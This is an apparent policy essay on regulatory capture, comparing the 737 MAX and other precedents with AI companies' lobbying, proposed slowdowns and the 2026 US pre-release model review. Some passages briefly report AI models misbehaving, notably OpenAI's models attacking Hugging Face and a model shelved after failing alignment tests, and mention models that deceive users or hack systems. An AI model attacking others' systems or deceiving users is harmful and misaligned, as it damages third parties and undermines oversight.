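The danger with the Boeing 737 MAX was leniency, as in corrosive capture. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some certification work on its behalf, because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. In 2009, it let Boeing start selecting and managing these employees itself. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

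MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail much further than originally planned, and key FAA officials didn't know. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA didn't understand MCAS well enough because Boeing's documents had never presented it as a complete system.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake in a simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents with delegated duties said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing had commercial reasons to hurry, because Airbus was already selling a competing aircraft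 and Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

Some of this was concealment rather than capture. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which could also have happened to an independent regulator. The better evidence of capture is the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other parts of Boeing's aircraft at the company's urging, for example on how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive flying engine debris. Manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in October 2018, but that law can't explain the crashes because the FAA had certified the MAX in 2017.

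In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and these employees may speak to FAA staff directly. Managers who put improper pressure on them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review the main assumptions about a new critical feature before it can delegate the work. Congress kept delegation because the FAA would otherwise have had to hire a large part of Boeing's engineering staff.

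### The four cases compared

| | Telephones | Airlines | Credit ratings | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the expertise | AT&T | Airlines and the board's staff | The large agencies | Boeing |
| Who set the criteria | AT&T, then the FCC | The board, under a vague law | SEC staff, then Congress and the SEC | The FAA, with Boeing checking much of its own compliance |
| Who could appeal | Competitors, to the FCC and the courts | Rejected airlines, to the courts | Rejected agencies had little recourse before 2006 | Boeing, to FAA managers |
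| What ended the problem | Published criteria and a duty to connect | Congress abolished control of entry | The 2006 law opened admission, but market shares and the payment conflict persisted | Two crashes led Congress to tighten delegation |

A right of appeal helped less than one might expect. Hush-A-Phone's makers won their appeal almost eight years after they first complained, and AT&T's next tariff kept most of the ban. On the 737 MAX, Boeing could take a disagreement to senior FAA officials, but the FAA's own engineers couldn't appeal those officials' decisions, and passengers didn't know there was a dispute.

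The telephone remedy is the most attractive one for AI, but it depended on harms that engineers could measure. The FCC could set a limit in milliwatts. Nobody can yet set a numerical limit on the help a model gives someone planning a biological attack, so AI reviewers would have to use more judgement than the FCC did. They could still work from a short list of harms and require the incumbent's new products to pass the same test, as the FCC did.

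Expertise is harder to transfer than authority. The FCC took over from AT&T the decision about which devices could connect to the telephone network. It still used standards from AT&T's engineers, which worked because outsiders could check a product against those standards. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing, but it had too few people who could tell when Boeing had left something out. A government that relies on AI developers' staff and test results would be in much the same position, as would an industry-funded testing body without enough specialists of its own.

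## Do AI companies seek safety rules in order to shut out rivals?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI systems above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from developers that broke its safety standards. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and was the best-known company in the field. Altman said the rules shouldn't slow down small companies, researchers or open-source developers. Still, Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors could explain why a market leader would ask Congress to license its own industry.

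In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that some chief executives seek regulation because they would make more money if it created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. The same week Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

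These critics had interests too. Andreessen's firm and Ng's fund invested in start-ups, and Meta was giving away its model weights. Congress never created the agency, so Altman's proposal was at most an attempt at capture. By May 2025 he had changed his mind, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to protect it from competitors, it gave up on the idea within two years.

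### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic then faced the same accusation. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, published an essay about his fear of the technology his company was building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

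Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later that the company had supported an exemption for smaller developers in California's SB 53. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. That is a good argument about start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but those that train their own models are competitors. Lawfare noted in January 2026 that some start-ups also deny that revenue thresholds spare them the burden of compliance.

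SB 53 was a disclosure law, so it could not keep a competitor's model off the market, but Anthropic's later proposals could. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the plan would still create delays that an incumbent could exploit.

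Sacks repeated his charge in August. An investor had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Amodei replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). In the argument that followed, Sacks warned that a regulatory agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Anthropic's proposals do generally exempt smaller developers or less capable models. But a company that caught up with Anthropic would lose that exemption and face its first review when a delay would help Anthropic most.

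### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen took his argument from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983 after working for American regulators. The title refers to two groups that support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws close the legal shops for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers profit without having to defend it in public.

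American rules on coal smoke are a well-known example. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted scrubbers because power stations might otherwise have switched to cleaner coal from the West. The pollution was harmful, but the coal producers' support helps to explain why the law favoured one expensive method over a simple limit on emissions.

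An incumbent's support for a safety rule therefore doesn't establish its motive or whether the rule is good. The tests it will accept are better evidence of its motive. A developer that sincerely worries about biological weapons should accept any test that detects the danger, including one its own model might fail, while one that worries about competitors has reason to insist on the method it already uses. This is only a rough guide, because a sincere developer may also believe its own method is best.

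Opponents of a rule can be as self-interested as its supporters, since a company can profit from avoiding a justified test. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists universities, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI threatens and that might also try to sway a central regulator.

People who sincerely advocate safety rules can also have money at stake. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Many signatories probably own shares in their employers, so they could lose money from a slowdown, or gain money if it protected their employers from competition.

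### What the companies supported and opposed

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was an early test of the accusation. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI, which had called for AI licensing a year earlier, opposed the bill and said such rules were a federal matter. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

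None of this seems to show a plan to exclude competitors. Anthropic asked California not to create a regulator, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had hoped to capture one.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower bill that California passed in 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements, which would have made compliance easier for OpenAI. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

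Amodei has listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, but in June 2025 Clark criticised the bill as too broad and warned that its fines could threaten smaller companies. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

The two companies differed again in Massachusetts. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic backed a bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with penalties that the state attorney general could enforce. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

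The companies also disagreed about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support it. Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Amodei opposed in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said separate rules in every state would bring the industry to a halt. Pre-emption would spare small developers, as well as large ones, the cost of following many different laws. But unless Congress replaced the state laws with strict federal ones, pre-emption would weaken regulation for everybody, so the main danger is corrosive capture.

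| Company | California's safety bills | Pre-emption in 2025 | Open-weight letter of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; sought an easier way to comply with SB 53 | For | Signed |
| Anthropic | Gave SB 1047 qualified support; endorsed SB 53 | Against the ten-year moratorium | Did not sign |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | For | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; welcomed SB 53 once it was law | For, according to press reports | Signed |
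| Microsoft | Played little public part | For, according to press reports | Signed |
| Nvidia | Played little public part | For | Signed |

### The open-weight letter

In July 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to respond to fast-improving Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July dozens of companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But they argued that defenders need capable models to counter attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique.

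Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open-weight AI. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more companies run models. But Google and OpenAI, which sell access to mostly closed models, also signed in support within days. OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that same week. The signature committed OpenAI to nothing, so it is weak evidence of what the company wanted.

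Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Sacks said the company "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei wrote that stopping American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable models from start-ups and universities exempt.

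Amodei argued that testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether their developers can reduce the risk. That is reasonable as long as testers accept safeguards that suit open models, whose developers cannot monitor users.

Anthropic also asked the government to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and to stop industrial-scale distillation. These measures would bind foreign competitors without restricting Anthropic's own models, although Amodei defended them on national security grounds. So Anthropic has sought some rules that bind both itself and its rivals, and others that bind only rivals. OpenAI has mostly sought lighter rules for itself, though it also asked for a ban on DeepSeek's models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have mainly resisted restrictions, but Google's Hassabis has proposed a self-regulatory organisation for the industry.

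### What lobbying records add

A company's lobbying is a useful check on its public statements. US federal lobbying reports list how much a company spent, which lobbyists it employed and which bills they discussed, but they don't have to state whether the company supported a bill or what changes it wanted. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, the main companies accused of seeking safety rules to shut out rivals, reported spending $1.76 million and $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, though its total covers many subjects besides AI.

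Press reports describe two companies lobbying for weaker rules than their public statements suggested. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, even as Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The company had argued that the law shouldn't treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. In June 2025 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, warned that a ban on regulation would hold the field back. The Financial Times had reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation.

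Political donations show a similar division. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

Disclosure reports also don't include the texts that companies draft for legislators. According to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026), an AI bill from Anthropic leaked in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive. Anthropic had already published a legislative proposal in June, so it wasn't hiding its general aims. But a bill's wording determines who has to comply, and outsiders can't compare a company's private draft with its public proposal unless the draft is released or leaked.

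### What research on industry influence has found

The 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 worried mainly about weak or missing regulation. Besides agenda-setting and advocacy, ten described "academic capture", in which companies influence research, for example through funding. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies. These counts don't measure how often companies used each channel or whether it worked. The interviews also predate Anthropic's call for an approval regime and the antitrust requests of 2026.

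Written comments on proposed rules offer more direct evidence, because researchers can compare what companies requested with what regulators did. Jason and Susan Yackee did this in 2006 for almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules, none of which concerned AI. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while comments from others did not. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) extends this kind of research to AI by examining how regulators get evidence from public comments.

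Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use their own safety work, including evaluations, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens.

### The antitrust requests

The accusation took a new form in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the leading developers slow down so that safety work could keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would later seek a global agreement.

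Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) described Amodei's request as a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had, at one stage earlier in the year, secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

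Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an exemption "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also rejected an approval regime and preferred to rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. His advice works only if each company is willing to slow down even when its competitors don't.

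Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, made this charge in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He argued that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb but start-ups cannot. He also predicted that an approval process based on model size would favour Anthropic over start-ups. But a start-up with a model below the size threshold wouldn't need approval, so his argument applies mainly to companies about to cross it.

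Erickson and Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator. Erickson pointed out that some of Anthropic's investors fund AI safety groups. Such ties are a good reason to have several evaluators and full disclosure of their funding, but they don't show that Anthropic directs the groups or that METR has favoured the company.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, considered some of the same facts as Erickson, but her main fear was that AI companies would escape the law, while Erickson's was that they would use it against start-ups. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she objected that AI companies wanted a regulator that dealt only with AI, pre-emption of state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. She argued that companies can control new regulatory systems more easily than old ones. She wanted additional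 safety laws, stronger liability and whistleblower laws, and enforcement through state attorneys general and private lawsuits. She attributed all three requests to "AI companies" in general, although Anthropic had opposed the moratorium in 2025.

Teachout also argued that companies can share safety information without an antitrust exemption. US antitrust authorities similarly said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber security threats were unlikely to break the law. But an agreement on how fast to develop new models would restrict competition directly. A narrow waiver for safety discussions would therefore need to exclude prices, customers and release dates, though it would be hard for companies to plan a slowdown without discussing release dates.

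A slowdown by the leading companies alone wouldn't shut out their rivals. Erickson put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so Anthropic and OpenAI would lose their lead if they paused for four months while everyone else continued. They could keep it only if the slowdown also applied to the companies behind them, and Amodei has called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators. He may want this because one reckless developer could undo everyone else's caution, but the requirement would also protect Anthropic's position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the current winner of the race and as preparing to sell shares to the public.

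### Costs the companies have accepted

The companies' best reply is that they have delayed their own products. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and some of its largest training runs for longer. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

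On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited employees' use of the model and planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train their successors. Anthropic had already given METR and two other outside organisations access similar to that of its employees.

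In August Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by 5 per cent, the six-week delay cost the company about $375 million in revenue. A company that cared only about keeping out competitors could have lobbied for regulation without giving up that revenue.

How much this reveals depends on what a purely self-interested company would have done. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company is sincere or self-interested, and expects a sincere one to delay a risky model 60 per cent of the time and a self-interested one 30 per cent. After a delay, the probability that the company is sincere rises from 50 per cent to

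(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 67 per cent

If a self-interested company would delay 50 per cent of the time, the figure is only about 55 per cent. These numbers are invented, but self-interested companies do have reasons to delay. A model that deceives its users or hacks into other companies' systems can lead to lawsuits and frighten investors. The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A voluntary delay may also persuade legislators to impose a similar one on competitors, which would let the company keep its lead. Amodei has said he wants Anthropic's example to influence the rest of the industry, and he favours a law that would require companies to pause training when safeguards are inadequate.

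He also said that Anthropic could extend the delay if its safeguards were still not good enough in January. Extending it while competitors released new models would be better evidence of sincerity than the original six-week delay, because Anthropic would be losing customers with no assurance that anyone else would slow down.

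## Does the US pre-release review of 2026 favour large developers?

Anthropic chose its six-week delay, but a US government review can also hold back a new model for a month or more. President Trump ordered the review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. Officials finished the detailed rules by 1 August and explained them only to invited companies, so critics suspect that the review favours large developers.

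### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), bases its review on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would not be covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency had 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models.

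The benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities and sets the threshold above which the model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets officials choose whom to tell. The order doesn't mention appeals, and its last section rules out using it as the basis for legal claims against the government. A telephone manufacturer under the FCC's registration programme could ask which published limit its product had exceeded, but the order gives AI developers no such right.

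Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and then work with them to select "trusted partners", which get the model before everyone else. The stated purpose of this early access is to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

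Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often say, and the partners may have the model to themselves for any length of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with vetted partners in the summer of 2026, before the framework existed. A model that went through a full 30-day review and then 13 days with partners would reach the public 43 days late. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the best models could by then handle tasks about 31 per cent longer (2^(43/110) ≈ 1.31).

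The order also includes a clause stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026), the administration had considered a mandatory 90-day review before settling on a voluntary 30-day one.

### What officials told companies in August

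On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies on the framework at the White House. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials hadn't clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk".

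Officials reportedly wanted developers to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. This makes the results more relevant, but it prevents a developer from completing the review while it is still training the model. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. Since AI companies use unreleased models in their own work, a leading developer could lose up to a month of internal use as well as a month of sales.

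The framework seems to leave out open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the framework. Two people who attended the briefing gave a similar account to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, but *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that officials had ruled out testing such models only for the time being.

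### Who attended the briefing

Reporters disagree about whether smaller companies had a chance to learn the rules. On the day of the briefing, Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. Five weeks later, Semafor's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations.

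Other reports don't settle the matter. Semafor reported in August that officials briefed "a handful" of companies, and Nolan's source also spoke of a handful, although she and Forlini both work for Fortune. Gao put the number at more than ten. Reporters named six large companies, including Google, so Gao's count leaves room for several others. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* referred to staff-level "meetings" that day, which may explain why accounts of the attendance differ.

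Forlini's and Gold's reports can both be accurate. A few smaller companies may have attended one briefing while officials left most of the industry out of two months of discussions. "Smaller" may also mean only smaller than Microsoft, which would include companies worth several billion dollars. A list of those invited would resolve the conflict, but the White House hasn't released one.

Supporters of open models attended the briefing, so the claim that officials excluded open-source developers also needs qualifying. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were all there, and all three had signed the July letter defending open-weight models. People at the briefing told Axios that it included a discussion of open models. But these three are among the largest companies in the world, and a university group or a start-up might have raised different concerns.

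### Why the framework stayed private

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plans, and it didn't answer Semafor's question about its reasons. One official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. The order doesn't require publication. But according to Semafor, officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

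Security is one possible reason not to publish the framework. The Next Web points out that attackers could use it to learn which capabilities the government checks. But the order already classifies the benchmark, which would contain most of that information.

Officials may also have wanted to be able to change the rules quickly, although an agency can revise a public document as often as a private one. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that a regulatory scheme based on a fixed state of knowledge would have unintended consequences, but he was arguing against rigid legislation, not for secrecy.

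### Three possible advantages for incumbents

The invited companies learned the rules first, so they could prepare the documents and the secure environment before submitting a model. Uninvited companies had to rely on newspapers. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that hadn't attended might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

This advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Leaks soon revealed which types of model the framework covered and how long a review could last. If officials hadn't defined the main terms, the people at the briefing didn't know them either. An uninvited developer can also ask the government whether its model is covered, though this only removes the disadvantage if officials answer everyone equally promptly. Companies that have been through a review have probably learned more than anyone did at the briefing. In October Curi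 reported that the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and that they had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Customers may also prefer a model that the government has examined. Some people in the industry told Nolan that leaving out open-weight models could hurt their developers by steering buyers towards "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. The order doesn't provide for a certificate, so the label would be informal. A cautious bank might still ask whether a model has been through the review, and an open-weight developer that can't enter it would have to say no.

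The selection of trusted partners could give large developers an advantage with early customers. A hospital group that gets a model weeks before its general release may build its security systems around that model and be slow to switch. Developers can offer private previews without a government framework, but an invitation with official backing is harder for a hospital to turn down. The selection also affects companies that build on other developers' models, because a security firm with early access can improve its product before a competitor without access does. In its lawsuit over the framework, the non-profit Protect Democracy argued that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way of becoming trusted partners.

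### Who would wait longest

The main argument against an incumbent advantage is that many of the incumbents' competitors don't have to wait at all. Suppose a covered model spends the full 30 days in review and 13 days with trusted partners, and an uninvited company needs another 20 days (an invented figure) to prepare its submission. A competitor whose model isn't covered would have none of these delays. Any company could decline the review, but among those that take part, whether a developer is at a disadvantage depends heavily on which of its competitors are covered.

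| Type of model | Wait before general release |
|---|---|
| Covered closed model from an invited company | 43 days |
| Covered closed model from an uninvited company | 63 days |
| Closed model that the framework doesn't cover | None |
| Open-weight model | None |

An invited company has a 20-day advantage over an uninvited one that has caught up with it, but loses 43 days to every competitor outside the review. Most companies trying to catch up don't yet have a state-of-the-art model, so in its first months the review probably slowed the leaders more than their challengers. An entrant would be at a disadvantage once it reached the frontier with a closed model, which is when it would first compete directly with the leaders.

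The review's exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nolan noted that it leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies might not have joined a voluntary American review anyway, but the exclusion also covers American open-weight developers. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote in August that open models couldn't yet match the best American closed ones. While that gap lasts, few open models would reach a state-of-the-art threshold, so excluding them changes little. If an open model does reach it, a review before release would matter more than for a closed model, because nobody can recall published weights.

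### The coalition letter and the records lawsuit

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and details of how the review operates.

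The consumer group Public Citizen signed the letter, and so did Americans for Prosperity, which usually opposes regulation. None of the 28 signatories is a frontier developer hoping to slow a competitor, so the letter is more credible than a competitor's complaint would be. But it describes a danger without naming any smaller developer that lost time or customers because it hadn't seen the framework.

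Protect Democracy had already sued for records in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. It had requested them from four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and none had produced any by the time it sued. The National Cyber Director's office had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access to models. It also asked what legal authority the government has for the review, but it did not request the classified benchmark or threshold. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. The group argued that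 waiting would make the records useless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may involve another decision under rules that nobody can check.

The framework was not published by that date. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said on 13 October that it was still private. By early December there were no reports of a ruling in the case, a published framework or an amendment to the order. The president's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting.

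### Why critics call it licensing

Critics from different political camps say the review works like a licence even though the order calls it voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in an article also by Conner, made the same charge, citing the government's conduct in June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for official approval before a general release. Conner argues that a company that has seen this can't treat a government request as optional.

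In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, and argued that even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. An analyst at Georgetown University told Gao that the arrangement was a system of "soft compliance", in which a company couldn't refuse once the White House decided that its model was a security risk.

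The administration's main answer is that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. An article in Just Security accepts that disclaimer and argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created a compulsory permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for legislators, also says the order stops short of formal licensing. The briefing warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the dangers.

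The legal argument is correct about the order, but Anthropic's models went off the market under a different power, export control. Protect Democracy says that the government had never before used this power to restrict access to an AI model, and that it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. A court might eventually have ruled against the government, but few companies would risk losing their main product while they waited for a ruling. So although the review is legally voluntary, the largest developers have good reason to treat it as compulsory. If one of them released a covered model without a review and faced no consequences, the case for calling the review a licence would be much weaker.

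A de facto licence doesn't necessarily help incumbents, since so far they are the ones who have needed it. Conner mainly fears political abuse, and suggests that a president could block one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps a competitor his family had invested in. That would be regulatory capture only if the favoured company had sought that treatment.

### The Joint Commitment

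On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published voluntary safety pledges, known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump has called the agreement "morally binding", which presumably means that it cannot be enforced in court.

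Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board supervision. Kupor and other officials told Curi that audits and reports to boards could be as powerful as traditional regulation because of securities law. A company that misled its shareholders about an audit could face lawsuits or penalties. This threat would be greatest for publicly traded companies.

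The commitment originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

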